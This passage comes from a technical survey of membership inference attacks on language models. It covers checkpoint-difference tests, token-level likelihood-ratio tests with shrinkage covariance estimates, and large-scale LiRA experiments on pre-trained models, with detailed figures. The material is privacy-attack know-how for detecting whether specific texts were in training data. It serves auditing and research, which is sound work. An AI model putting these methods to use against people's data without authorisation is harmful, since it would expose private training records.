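The researchers inserted most of the documents only once. One exposure lowered the average loss on previously unseen documents by 0.022 per token, after subtracting the change for the partner documents. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 1,000 updates and compared each with the twin's. Documents from the first 4,000 updates kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end. The true share is probably lower, because the nearest checkpoint came an average of 495 updates after the insertion, when part of the effect may already have faded. Such fading should make texts seen late in training easier to detect, but timing made little difference to the final model in this experiment. Early documents probably had a larger initial effect, because the learning rate, which sets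 the size of each update, was higher then.

Even with the twin's loss for comparison, which no real tester would have, the final model gave only weak evidence of whether a single document was in the training data. The difference between the two models' losses had an AUC of 0.767 and a TPR of 3.8% at an FPR of 1%.

Without a comparison model, the effect is indistinguishable from ordinary variation between texts. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a Pythia checkpoint from just before the end of the first pass through the training data, counting texts the model had already seen as members and later ones as non-members. Because the developers had shuffled the data, both groups came from the same distribution, and classifiers that used only the text scored no better than guessing. Six attacks without shadow models had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513 on five models with 70 million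 to 2.8 billion parameters.

### Comparing the versions before and after an update

If a text affects the model mostly through one update, a tester should compare the model just before that update with the model just after it. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (Michel, Basu and Kaufmann, 2026) proves that this is the best approach in a simple case, where the "model" is the running average of all the numbers received so far.

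Suppose numbers with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 arrive in batches of ten, and their running average is 0.02 after four batches and 0.12 after five. The fifth batch must then have averaged 5 × 0.12 − 4 × 0.02 = 0.52. Batch averages have a standard deviation of 0.32, so replacing one number in the batch with a target of 5 raises its expected average from 0 to 0.5, or 1.6 standard deviations. After ten batches, the same target shifts the running average by only half a standard deviation. That shift keeps shrinking as training continues, but the shift in the fifth batch's average stays at 1.6 standard deviations.

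The same argument applies to a sequence of neural networks $\theta_0, \ldots, \theta_T$ if each depends on the past only through the one before it. If the target can have entered only at step $\tau$, the likelihood ratio for the whole sequence reduces to the ratio for that step:

$$\frac{p(\theta_0,\ldots,\theta_T \mid \text{IN at } \tau)}{p(\theta_0,\ldots,\theta_T \mid \text{OUT})} = \frac{p(\theta_\tau \mid \theta_{\tau-1}, \text{IN at } \tau)}{p(\theta_\tau \mid \theta_{\tau-1}, \text{OUT})}$$

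All the other steps have the same probability under both hypotheses, so they cancel out. Michel and colleagues call this the *isolation property* and derive two kinds of test from it.

A tester with the models' parameters can check whether they moved in the direction that training on the target would have pushed them, beyond the movement expected from ordinary data. A tester who can only query the models uses the change in the target's loss, as a difference or a ratio:

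$$\Delta_\tau = L_{\tau-1}(x) - L_\tau(x), \qquad R_\tau = \frac{L_{\tau-1}(x)}{L_\tau(x)}$$

In the table of invented losses, $\Delta$ at the third checkpoint is 0.15 with the text and 0.05 without it. Jagielski and colleagues had proposed related tests in 2023, including one that takes the largest loss drop between any two successive versions. That test can be used without knowing when the text entered the training data, but it has more chances of a false positive. In the running-average case, a test with an FPR of 1% at each step has an FPR of 9.6% over ten steps.

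Michel and colleagues audited a simple classifier trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and released in five successive versions. They used differentially private training, which limits each example's influence and adds noise. Its parameter ε caps how much one example can change the result, and a smaller ε gives more protection. At ε = 8, the tests had these AUCs:

| Test | AUC |
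|---|---|
| Parameter change at the known step | 0.623 |
| Parameter change, largest over all steps | 0.608 |
| Loss difference at the known step | 0.534 |
| Loss ratio at the known step | 0.533 |
| LiRA on the final version only | 0.509 |

In a separate experiment without noise, the auditor saw the model after each of ten updates on batches of 64 pictures. The parameter test separated members from non-members almost perfectly, while two loss-based tests that did not use the insertion time had AUCs of about 0.80 and 0.65. These conditions favoured the auditor, who had chosen the target from 1,000 candidates for having the most unusual effect on the parameters.

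Michel and colleagues did not run experiments on language models, and large-scale pre-training breaks several of their assumptions. The isolation property fails if the target appears in more than one step, if the tester cannot see the model as it was just before training on the target, or if the optimiser carries over information from earlier updates, as the optimisers commonly used for language models do. Saved checkpoints are also far apart. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the model processed 512,000 blocks of text between one checkpoint and the next, so a single document accounts for a tiny part of the change.

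A text's loss can also fall between two versions of a model because of training on related texts. Banaei and colleagues found that their model's loss on scientific papers they had never inserted was 0.042 per token lower than its twin's. Inserting a paper lowered the loss by only a further 0.023. A tester relying on the raw loss difference would therefore have mistaken an effect of training on similar papers for evidence of membership. To separate the two effects, a tester needs matched texts that the developer certainly left out.

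### Distilled trajectories on language models

No published attack appears to use distillation to reconstruct a language model's loss trajectory. Liu and colleagues' only test on text used a small network that sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics and, like an image classifier, gave one loss per post. *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) covers attacks on distilled language models, but does not use distillation to reconstruct a trajectory.

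The closest related work is *Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026). Diffusion language models learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens instead of predicting the next one. The attack measures how a text's loss changes as the share of hidden tokens rises from 5% to 50%, and trains a classifier on the result. This "trajectory" comes from a single finished model, not from successive stages of training.

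Distillation would probably help less with a model that saw each text only once. The student's losses would track its own progress in imitating the target, and would not show the step at which the target saw the text. They might still show how hard the text is to predict, but an OUT model's loss measures that directly. Imitating a large language model would also take a great deal of text and computation, so TrajectoryMIA would lose much of the computational advantage it has when attacking small classifiers.

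## Using the loss of every token in the likelihood-ratio test

Calculating a text's average loss already produces the loss of every token. Rossi and colleagues run LiRA on the vector of these losses instead of their average. They use the same shadow models and query each model once per text, so the change adds almost no computation. On a fine-tuned language model, using the vector raised the TPR at an FPR of 0.01% from 2.7% to 18.8%.

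### What averaging discards

Averaging the loss gives every token equal weight. This works well if training on a text lowers the loss on all its tokens by about the same amount. But training may leave the loss on common words unchanged and lower it only on a few tokens, such as a surname or a street number. In a text of 128 tokens, a drop of 2 in the loss on one token lowers the average by only 0.016.

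Ordinary variation on the other tokens can easily hide a drop of that size. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a pre-trained Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on a small dataset of 10,000 texts, then compared its loss on each token with the loss before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning lowered the loss by an average of 0.393 per token on members and 0.331 on non-members. The largest drops were on words that were common throughout the dataset and so occurred in both members and non-members. A few such tokens can change a text's average by more than membership does.

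Averaging also ignores how token losses vary together across models. For example, a shadow model that has learned more about cooking will probably predict several words of a recipe better than other models do. The loss on one token therefore helps the tester judge whether the loss on another is unusual.

### A two-token example

Suppose a text has two tokens. Across models, the loss on each token has a standard deviation of 1, and the two losses have a correlation of 0.8. Training on the text lowers the mean loss on the first token by 1 and doesn't change the mean loss on the second.

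A tester could combine the two losses in three ways. For each, the *separation* $d$ is the gap between the IN and OUT means of the combined score, divided by the score's standard deviation. The AUC is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, with $\Phi$ as in the offline LiRA score.

| Test | Score | Separation | AUC | TPR at 0.01% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged loss | $(\ell_1 + \ell_2)/2$ | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.07% |
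| Tokens treated as independent | $\ell_1$ | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.33% |
| Full covariance | $\ell_1 - 0.8\,\ell_2$ | 1.67 | 0.88 | 2.0% |

Averaging halves the shift to 0.5 but hardly reduces the noise, because the two losses are strongly correlated. The average has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{(1 + 1 + 2 \times 0.8)/4} = 0.95$.

A tester who treats the token losses as independent ignores the second token, because membership doesn't change its loss. The test statistic then keeps the full shift of 1 and has a standard deviation of 1.

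The full test uses the second token's loss to predict the first's. When the second loss is 1 above its mean, the first is usually about 0.8 above its own, whether or not the text is a member. Subtracting 0.8 times the second loss from the first removes this shared variation. Membership still shifts the result by 1, but the standard deviation falls to $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$.

The last column shows why gains at very low FPRs can look dramatic. The full test has about three times the separation of the averaged loss but 28 times the TPR.

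The three tests can disagree about whether the evidence favors membership. Suppose the OUT models have mean losses of 3.0 and 2.0 on the two tokens, and the IN models have mean losses of 2.0 and 2.0. The target's losses are 2.8 and 3.0. Its average loss, 2.9, is higher than the mean for either group, so the averaged test gives a log-ratio of −0.4. Treating the tokens as independent gives −0.3, because 2.8 is closer to 3.0 than to 2.0. But the target's loss on the second token is above the mean for both groups, so the tester should expect a higher loss on the first token too, about 3.8 from a non-member and 2.8 from a member. The full test gives +1.4, so the observed losses are four times as probable if the text is a member as if it is not.

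Averaging sometimes does no harm. If training on the text lowered both losses by 1, all three tests would have the same separation, 1.05. The advantage of the vector depends on how unevenly training changes the losses of a text's tokens.

### The test with a vector of losses

For a text of $T$ tokens, the IN models' loss vectors have a mean vector $\mu_{\text{in}}$, with one mean per token, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_{\text{in}}$. The matrix has $T$ rows and $T$ columns. Its diagonal holds the variance of each token's loss, and the other entries show how strongly each pair of losses varies together. The OUT models have their own $\mu_{\text{out}}$ and $\Sigma_{\text{out}}$. Rossi and colleagues model both groups with multivariate Gaussians, which generalise the bell curve to several dimensions. If $\mathbf{s}$ is the target's loss vector, the test is

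$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\mathbf{s} \mid \mu_{\text{in}}, \Sigma_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal{N}(\mathbf{s} \mid \mu_{\text{out}}, \Sigma_{\text{out}})}$$

Its logarithm has the same three parts as the formula for a single score:

$$\log \Lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{s}-\mu_{\text{out}})^\top \Sigma_{\text{out}}^{-1}(\mathbf{s}-\mu_{\text{out}}) - \tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{s}-\mu_{\text{in}})^\top \Sigma_{\text{in}}^{-1}(\mathbf{s}-\mu_{\text{in}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{|\Sigma_{\text{out}}|}{|\Sigma_{\text{in}}|}$$

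Multiplying by the inverse matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ replaces division by the variance. It gives less weight to tokens whose losses vary widely between models and corrects for correlations between token losses. The determinants $|\Sigma_{\text{in}}|$ and $|\Sigma_{\text{out}}|$ measure the overall spread of the losses in each group.

If the Gaussian model and its parameters were exactly right, this test would be at least as good as any other test that uses the vector, including a test on the averaged loss. This guarantee does not hold with estimated parameters.

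The averaged-loss attack treats the tokens as independent, as Rossi and colleagues say, but it also assumes that training shifts every token's loss equally. For example, if two tokens have uncorrelated losses and training shifts only one of them, by 1, the average has a separation of 0.71, while a test that uses the tokens separately has a separation of 1.

The version of LiRA that Carlini and colleagues used on altered copies of an image also takes several scores. But it assumes the scores have equal variance and are uncorrelated, so it would not use the dependence between tokens.

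### More entries than models can estimate

Averaged-loss LiRA estimates four numbers per text. For the 128-token texts that Rossi and colleagues used, each covariance matrix has 128 variances and 8,128 covariances between pairs of tokens, or 8,256 distinct entries. With 64 models, each text has about 32 IN vectors and 32 OUT vectors for estimating these entries.

The usual estimate, the sample covariance, averages the products of the losses' deviations from their means. The tester cannot invert it unless there are more models than tokens. With two models and two tokens, for example, the two loss vectors are points on a plane, and a straight line always passes through both. The sample correlation is therefore exactly +1 or −1, whatever the true correlation. Some combination of the two losses then has zero estimated variance, and the formula divides by zero. With 32 models and 128 tokens, the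 sample covariance shows no variation in at least 97 of the 128 dimensions.

The test needs many more models than tokens. If 128 token losses were uncorrelated and each had a variance of 1, a sample covariance from 242 models would, according to random-matrix theory, show variances ranging from about 0.07 for some combinations of tokens to 3.0 for others. The underestimated variances do the most damage because the test divides by them. In the two-token example, if the tester estimated the correlation as 0.99 instead of 0.8, the log-ratio would jump from +1.4 to +35. Non-members with errors like this would rank above most members, and an attack with a low FPR can tolerate very few such non-members.

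### Shrinking the covariance matrix

The simplest solution is to estimate only the 128 variances and set every covariance to zero. This is the test that treats tokens as independent. *Shrinkage* keeps some of the correlations by blending the sample covariance $S$ with a simple matrix that the tester can always invert:

$$\hat{\Sigma} = (1-\rho)\,S + \rho\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(S)}{p}\,I$$

Here $p$ is the number of tokens, and the trace $\operatorname{tr}(S)$ is the sum of the variances. The identity matrix $I$ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the second matrix gives every token the average variance and no correlation with any other token. The coefficient $\rho$ runs from 0, which leaves the sample covariance unchanged, to 1, which replaces it with the second matrix.

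Rossi and colleagues choose $\rho$ by *oracle approximating shrinkage* (OAS), from *Shrinkage Algorithms for MMSE Covariance Estimation* (Chen, Wiesel and colleagues, 2009). That work addressed problems such as signal processing with arrays of sensors, where there are often more variables than samples. The ideal coefficient minimises the expected squared error of the blended matrix, but calculating it requires the true covariance. The researchers start from a guess at the covariance, calculate the best coefficient for that guess, use the resulting matrix as the next guess, and repeat. They proved that the process converges to

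$$\rho = \min\left(1,\; \frac{(1-2/p)\operatorname{tr}(S^2) + \operatorname{tr}(S)^2}{(n+1-2/p)\left[\operatorname{tr}(S^2) - \operatorname{tr}(S)^2/p\right]}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of models. The quantity in square brackets is the squared distance between the sample covariance and the simple matrix. When they are close, the formula shrinks heavily, because the apparent correlations are probably noise. It shrinks less as the number of models grows. scikit-learn's *oas function*, a widely used Python implementation, omits the $2/p$ terms, which are only 0.016 for 128 tokens.

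Suppose 128 token losses each have a variance of 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.2. The ideal shrinkage coefficient, which OAS is meant to approximate, would be 0.45 with 32 models, 0.29 with 64 and 0.09 with 256.

A partly shrunk matrix can still capture most of the benefit. In the two-token example, a shrinkage coefficient of 0.25 lowers the correlation from 0.8 to 0.6, and a test that uses 0.6 has a separation of 1.58, compared with the ideal 1.67. A coefficient of 0.5 lowers the correlation to 0.4 and the separation to 1.39, which is still better than ignoring the correlation.

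To check the estimates on real losses, Rossi and colleagues fine-tuned 484 copies of Pythia 1B, a language model with one billion parameters, and used the sample covariance from all of them as a benchmark. They tested 1,000 texts of 128 tokens. OAS came closer to the benchmark than the alternatives when there were few models, and matched it when there were many. Estimates with no correlations stayed far from the benchmark however many models they used. The benchmark is imperfect because only about 242 of the 484 models were IN models for any one text.

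A drawback of OAS is that it pulls each token's variance towards the average, even though tokens differ greatly in how much their losses vary. If the average variance is 1 and a token's own variance is 0.1, a coefficient of 0.3 raises it to 0.37. The test then gives that token about a quarter of the weight it should have, although a small shift in a steady loss is especially good evidence. Shrinking towards a matrix that kept each token's own variance would avoid this, but Rossi and colleagues did not test one.

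The OAS formula also assumes Gaussian data. Lewis (2026) tested it in *Extending the Oracle Approximating Shrinkage to General Distributions* on simulated data with 120 variables and only 30 samples, nearly the same proportions as 128 tokens and 32 models. The table shows the average error of each estimate as a multiple of the size of the true matrix. The heavy-tailed data came from a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which produces extreme values much more often than a Gaussian.

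| Estimate | Gaussian data | Heavy-tailed data |
|---|---|---|
| Sample covariance | 1.56 | 2.18 |
| OAS | 0.59 | 1.19 |
| OAS with Lewis's correction | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Ledoit–Wolf, an earlier shrinkage method | 0.59 | 0.63 |

OAS shrinks too little on heavy-tailed data. Lewis's correction adds a term that measures how much the data departs from a Gaussian. The Ledoit–Wolf method, which doesn't assume Gaussian data, did equally well.

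Token losses may well have heavy tails. In the fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, 1.77% of the loss differences on members' tokens lay more than three standard deviations from the mean, compared with 0.3% for a Gaussian. But that is variation between different tokens under one pair of models. The test depends on how the loss on the same token varies between shadow models, and that distribution could be closer to a Gaussian. A single token's loss also isn't smoothed by averaging over a text, and it bunches up near 0 when a model predicts the token almost perfectly, as an image classifier's loss does.

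### One covariance for IN and OUT

Rossi and colleagues also use a single covariance matrix for both groups. They subtract the IN mean from each IN vector and the OUT mean from each OUT vector, then estimate one matrix from the combined results. This doubles the number of vectors used for each estimate, from about 32 to about 64. Two groups are *homoscedastic* if they have the same covariance and *heteroscedastic* if they don't. One sentence in the paper reverses these terms, but the paper's definitions and results follow the standard usage.

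With a shared matrix $\Sigma$, the squared terms and the determinants in the log-ratio cancel, leaving

$$\log \Lambda = (\mu_{\text{in}}-\mu_{\text{out}})^\top \Sigma^{-1}\left(\mathbf{s} - \frac{\mu_{\text{in}}+\mu_{\text{out}}}{2}\right)$$

The score is now a weighted sum of the token losses. In the two-token example, the weights are proportional to −1 and +0.8. Brännvall derives the same simplification for attacks that use one score per example.

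Using the same variance for IN and OUT at each token removes a large source of error. Suppose a text has 128 uncorrelated tokens and training on it has no effect on its losses, so the true log-ratio is 0. If the tester estimates separate variances for every token from 32 IN models and 32 OUT models, the errors in those variances alone give the log-ratio a standard deviation of about 3. With shared variances, these errors cancel exactly.

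The drawback of a shared matrix is that the test ignores any difference in spread between the two groups. Brännvall points out that on images and tabular data, such differences are strong evidence of membership when there are enough models to estimate them. On text, Rossi and colleagues found that a shared matrix was usually closer to their benchmark than separate matrices were, especially with few models.

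### The experiments on PersonaChat

Rossi and colleagues tested six versions of LiRA. Each uses the averaged loss, the token losses treated as independent, or the token losses with an OAS covariance matrix, with either separate or shared variances for IN and OUT. The averaged loss with separate variances is ordinary LiRA.

They attacked two kinds of language model. The first was a small LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design that reads a text one token at a time, which they trained from scratch for 10 epochs, and the second was Pythia 1B, which they fine-tuned for 7 epochs. They trained both on PersonaChat, a set of conversations in which people describe themselves, which they chose because it resembles data with real privacy risks.

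To measure memorisation, the researchers used *canaries*, texts deliberately added to the training data. They ran one set of experiments with 10,000 ordinary canaries from PersonaChat's test set and another with 10,000 sequences of random tokens. Random sequences approximate the worst case, because a model can hardly predict them unless it has trained on them.

For each model design and type of canary, they trained 64 models, with each canary in the training data of exactly half of them. Each model served in turn as the target, with the other 63 as its shadow models. The table gives the TPR, in percent, at an FPR of 0.01%.

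| Test | Pythia, ordinary | Pythia, random | LSTM, ordinary | LSTM, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged loss, separate variances | 2.72 | 89.66 | 0.01 | 4.33 |
| Averaged loss, shared variance | 4.09 | 91.26 | 0.01 | 88.25 |
| Independent tokens, separate variances | 2.37 | 99.18 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Independent tokens, shared variances | 20.72 | 99.30 | 0.04 | 95.00 |
| OAS, separate covariances | 13.81 | 99.57 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
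| OAS, shared covariance | 18.81 | 99.37 | 0.87 | 30.72 |

The most quoted result is that the new test uncovers up to 87.5 times as much memorisation as ordinary LiRA. It comes from the LSTM with ordinary canaries, where the shared OAS test had a TPR of 0.87% and ordinary LiRA had 0.01%. The ratio is large mainly because ordinary LiRA did no better than guessing. Each target had 5,000 members, so the new test caught about 44 of them and missed more than 99%.

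On Pythia with ordinary canaries, the same test caught about 940 members out of 5,000, 6.9 times as many as the 136 caught by ordinary LiRA. At an FPR of 0.1%, the ratio fell to 3.6, with a TPR of 31.0% for the test and 8.7% for ordinary LiRA.

Much of the improvement on Pythia came from keeping the tokens separate and sharing the variances, rather than from modelling correlations. The test that treats tokens as independent, with shared variances, did slightly better than OAS at both FPRs (20.7% against 18.8%, and 37.0% against 31.0%). Neither change helped much alone. From a baseline TPR of 2.7%, sharing the variance of the averaged loss raised the TPR only to 4.1%, and separating the tokens without sharing variances lowered it to 2.4%.

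This result is compatible with the finding that OAS estimates the covariance better on the same kind of model. OAS is designed to bring the matrix close to the true one entry by entry, but the test uses the inverse of the matrix, which depends heavily on the smallest variances. OAS inflates those variances, which can weaken the attack even when the matrix is more accurate.

Modeling the correlations between token losses made a clear difference on the LSTM with ordinary canaries. There, the shared OAS test caught about 20 times as many members as the shared test that treats tokens as independent, although both TPRs were below 1%.

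Almost every test detected nearly all the random sequences in Pythia's training data, but the LSTM results varied far more. There, the shared test with independent tokens detected 95.0% of the random sequences, while the shared OAS test detected 30.7%, well below the 88.3% that the shared test detected from the averaged loss alone. This is an exception to Rossi and colleagues' conclusion that modelling correlations never truly hurts. They suggest choosing the test by examining the covariance matrix. If it is nearly diagonal, treating the tokens as independent is more accurate with fewer models, while OAS suits tokens that interact strongly.

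Ordinary LiRA identified 92.5% of the LSTM's random sequences at an FPR of 0.1% but only 4.3% at 0.01%. The TPR probably fell so steeply because a few non-members received extremely high scores, which forced the threshold above most members' scores. Poorly estimated variances would produce this pattern, and sharing the variance raised the TPR at an FPR of 0.01% to 88.3%.

With 5,000 non-members per target, an FPR of 0.01% allows half a false positive per target, or 32 across all 64 targets. The targets share the same canaries and largely the same shadow models, so these 32 are not independent observations. Small differences between the tests at this FPR may therefore be due to chance, though chance could hardly explain the gap between 2.7% and 18.8%. The set of texts flagged as members may also be less stable than the TPRs, as Jebreel and Sánchez found for images. They recommend using LiRA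 to rank examples by risk.

### Using only some of the tokens

Rossi and colleagues also tried shortening the loss vector, which leaves fewer numbers to estimate. One method divides the text into blocks and averages the losses within each. Using one block gives the ordinary averaged loss, and using 128 gives the full vector. Two other methods keep only the tokens with the smallest or the largest losses.

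No method was best in every setting. With ordinary canaries, the best attack used all 128 tokens on Pythia but only the two tokens with the smallest losses on the LSTM. A tester could choose the method by treating shadow models as stand-in targets, since their training data is known. Choosing it by its success on the real target would require already knowing which examples that model was trained on.

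Keeping token scores separate can also show which parts of a text a model has memorised. *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (2025) does this with a different attack.

### How the results change with more shadow models

With the 484 copies of Pythia 1B, Rossi and colleagues measured how each test's TPR at an FPR of 0.01% changes with the number of shadow models. The averaged-loss tests stopped improving at 32 models, while the tests on the full vector kept improving and ended far ahead. With fewer than 16 models, the averaged-loss test with a shared variance did slightly better than all the others. Sharing variances gave equal or better results at the same number of models, so it is the safer choice for a tester with few shadow models.

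The test on the averaged loss stops improving after relatively few shadow models because it needs only a few estimates per text. Once those estimates are accurate, adding shadow models cannot recover the information lost by averaging. The test on the full vector of token losses performs poorly with few shadow models because the tester must estimate how training shifts the loss on each of 128 tokens.

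As a rough calculation, suppose again that a text has 128 uncorrelated tokens, all with the same known variance, and that training on it has no effect. Errors in the estimated means then give the log-ratio a standard deviation of about 5.7 with eight IN and eight OUT models, 2.8 with 32 of each, and 1.0 with 242 of each. If the test uses the averaged loss instead, the standard deviation is only 0.5 with eight of each. With few models, the vector test can therefore detect a member only if training on it changed its losses enough to stand out from this noise.

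Brännvall found the same reversal when he compared simple and complex attacks, but he did not test language models, so the PersonaChat experiment is useful evidence that it also happens with text. The crossover point probably depends on the length of the text, since a longer text has more means and variances to estimate.

### An image generator with 1,024 positions

Rossi and colleagues also tested PixelCNN++, which generates a picture one pixel at a time, much as a language model generates text. They trained 64 copies on CIFAR-10 and used pictures from its test set as canaries. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels, so its loss vector has 1,024 entries and its covariance matrix has 524,800 distinct entries.

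All six tests performed about as well as guessing at FPRs of 0.1% and 0.01%. At 1%, only OAS did better than guessing. The researchers attribute this to strong correlations between the losses on different pixels, which the other tests ignore.

They also say that the models were undertrained. To reduce the computation, they trained for 50 epochs instead of the 5,000 in the original PixelCNN++ work, so the models may have memorised little that any test could detect. Or 63 shadow models may have been too few to estimate such a large matrix. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, so it is weak evidence about how the method would perform on texts of 1,000 tokens.

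### The limits of a fine-tuning experiment

Several features of the Pythia experiment make membership easier to detect. The model trained on each canary seven times, and the canaries were among the last texts it trained on, so there was little later training to erase their effect. The target and all the shadow models also started from the same pre-trained weights. They probably differed from one another less than models trained from different random weights would, which makes a small shift in a text's losses easier to detect.

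The researchers also knew the target's exact training settings and its other training data, as a developer auditing its own model would. An outsider would have to guess the settings and find similar data. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues found that LiRA still worked when the shadow models used a different architecture from the target's, but nobody has tested this with the token-by-token version.

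Rossi and colleagues did not test the full vector of token losses on a large model trained for only one pass over its data. Hayes and colleagues used the averaged loss and 128 shadow models, and their attack's AUC stayed below 0.7 on models they had trained for one pass over the usual amount of data for each model's size.

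## How well the attack works on pre-trained language models

Early attacks on pre-trained language models did little better than guessing, either because they were too crude or because a single pass over the training data leaves almost nothing to detect. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which by running LiRA on models they had pre-trained themselves. They first titled the paper *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* and later renamed it *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*.

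Both explanations were partly true. LiRA did better than guessing at every model size, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 when the researchers trained the models in the usual way. Many of its predictions about individual texts also changed when they retrained the target with a different random seed.

### Thousands of models trained on web pages

The researchers trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on C4, a public collection of cleaned-up web pages. For each attack, they drew a pool of texts and trained the target and 128 shadow models, each on a random half of the pool. Each text therefore had about 64 IN models and 64 OUT models. The largest pool held about 100 million texts, while earlier experiments of this kind on language models had used fewer than 100,000.

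The researchers used the Chinchilla scaling law, a 2022 guideline that recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter, to set the amount of training text for each model. C4 texts average about 400 tokens, so the smallest model trained on 500,000 texts and the largest on 50.9 million. Each model trained for one pass over its texts. The researchers used 128 shadow models because 256 gave almost no improvement, and they chose LiRA because it performed better than a rival attack, RMIA, when there were many shadow models.

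These conditions favoured the tester. The shadow models had the same design, training settings and data source as the target, and the researchers used texts they knew to be non-members to set the thresholds for classifying a text as a member.

### Model size has no simple effect

The table gives LiRA's AUC on models that passed once over the recommended amount of text.

| Parameters (millions) | Training texts (millions) | AUC |
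|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.592 |
| 44 | 2.2 | 0.620 |
| 85 | 4.25 | 0.699 |
| 140 | 7 | 0.683 |
| 302 | 15.1 | 0.689 |
| 489 | 24.4 | 0.547 |
| 604 | 30.2 | 0.654 |
| 1,018 | 50.9 | 0.553 |

The AUC rose with model size up to 85 million parameters, stayed level up to 302 million, and then fell, recovered and fell again. Hayes and colleagues had expected roughly the same result at every size, because the amount of text grows in proportion to the model.

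They offer two tentative explanations. Small differences between training runs can change how the attack classifies a few texts, which matters a lot when it identifies very few members. The Chinchilla law is also only one of several rules for choosing the amount of training text, so another might give steadier results.

The first explanation fits the lowest false-positive rates better than it fits the AUC. The AUC depends on how the attack ranks millions of texts, so a few changed verdicts could not lower it from 0.689 to 0.547, but larger differences between whole training runs could. When the researchers trained the 140-million-parameter model on 7 million texts for ten epochs, its AUC after the first epoch was 0.573, about 0.1 lower than that of a model of the same design after a complete one-epoch run. They attribute the gap to variation between runs and to very different learning rates.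 A one-epoch run ends with its learning rate at a tenth of the peak, whereas a ten-epoch run has probably reduced it much less after one epoch.

Smaller changes to the training settings had little effect. The AUC stayed between 0.660 and 0.676 when the researchers changed the shape of the learning-rate schedule, removed weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) or stopped limiting the size of each update.

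The low figures for the 489-million-parameter and 1,018-million-parameter models are therefore weak evidence that larger models are safer. The table also does not show how well the attack would work on models far larger than a billion parameters.

An AUC near 0.7 also corresponds to few confident detections. In a related experiment, LiRA had an average AUC of 0.706 and caught 10.4% of members at an FPR of 1% and 3.0% at an FPR of 0.1%. Those rates are low, but much better than guessing. The six attacks that Wang and colleagues ran on Pythia models near the end of one epoch had AUCs of about 0.5. The two experiments used different models and data, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how much the shadow models contribute.

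### More passes, fewer texts and larger models

Repetition makes members much easier to detect. Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model for one epoch on 2.2 million texts and another for two epochs on half of those texts, so both processed the same number of tokens. The AUC was 0.620 after one epoch and 0.744 after two.

Further passes raised it further. The 140-million-parameter model went from 0.573 after one epoch to 0.797 after ten. With only about 500,000 texts, the rise was faster:

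| Epochs completed | AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.604 |
| 2 | 0.864 |
| 3 | 0.944 |
| 13 to 20 | close to 1 |

LiRA can identify almost every member of a language model's training data when the model has trained on a small dataset for enough epochs. Its results after one epoch are weak mainly because seeing an example once changes the model very little, not because the attack works poorly on text in general.

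At very low false-positive rates, the attack sometimes caught fewer members after a later epoch than after an earlier one, an exception that the AUC doesn't show. The researchers suggest that these drops again reflect small differences between runs.

Exact repetition within the corpus mattered less. C4 contains duplicated pages, and the researchers removed texts that shared a long enough opening passage with another text, about 4% of the collection. LiRA's AUC on the 140-million-parameter model fell from 0.683 to 0.680. A stricter filter might have a larger effect, and we can learn little about the duplicated texts from an average over all texts.

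The researchers also trained 140-million-parameter models for one epoch each on between 50,000 and 10 million texts. The AUC peaked at 0.753 with about a million texts and was below 0.7 at both ends of the range.

The low figure for small datasets is surprising, since a text should matter more when there are fewer others. The small number of updates may explain it. At 128 texts per update, a model that passes once over 50,000 texts makes only about 390 updates, and the first 80 use a reduced learning rate. Such a model has learned little about language in general, so it has probably learned little from any one text. A model that trains on 10 million texts has many more updates in which to forget each one.

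The effect of model size was much clearer when the data was held fixed. Hayes and colleagues trained models of ten sizes, from 10 million to 1,018 million parameters, on about 8.4 million texts each, and attacked each size 16 times with different random seeds. At a given false-positive rate, the TPR rose steadily with the number of parameters. The sharp fall at 489 million parameters disappeared, which suggests that it was due more to the larger dataset or the details of the runs that showed it than to the model's design.

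In separate experiments on about 500,000 texts, the AUC also rose with model size, from 0.592 with 10 million parameters to 0.706 with 140 million and 0.752 with 302 million. A large model that trains on relatively little text has more capacity for each text. With 8.4 million texts, the 1,018-million-parameter model trained on a sixth of the recommended amount.

An auditor can therefore judge risk better from the number of epochs and the amount of text per parameter than from the number of parameters alone. If the pattern holds at larger scales, training a small model on far more text than the Chinchilla law recommends would make individual texts harder to detect.

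The TPR also varied more across the 16 attacks as the models grew, especially at low false-positive rates. For one of the larger sizes, the AUC was similar for every target, but the attack failed completely against one target at very low false-positive rates.

### Late texts and long texts

Some members are much easier to detect than others. To find out which, Hayes and colleagues calculated a membership probability from LiRA's two curves by dividing the height of the IN curve at the target's loss by the sum of both curves' heights at that loss. A probability of 0.5 means the loss fits both curves equally well.

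The experiment used 128 models with 140 million parameters, each trained on a random half of a pool of 16.8 million texts. Each model in turn was the target, so each text was a member of the training data for about 64 targets. The average membership probability for members was 0.543, barely above the 0.5 that would mean no evidence. A typical member's probability had a standard deviation of 0.143 across targets, so it often differed between two targets by more than the average effect of membership.

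This variation depends partly on when a text appeared in training. For most of a run, the texts in a typical batch had an average probability close to 0.5. The average rose towards the end, at around update 60,000 of roughly 65,000, and the effect of these late texts had the least time to fade.

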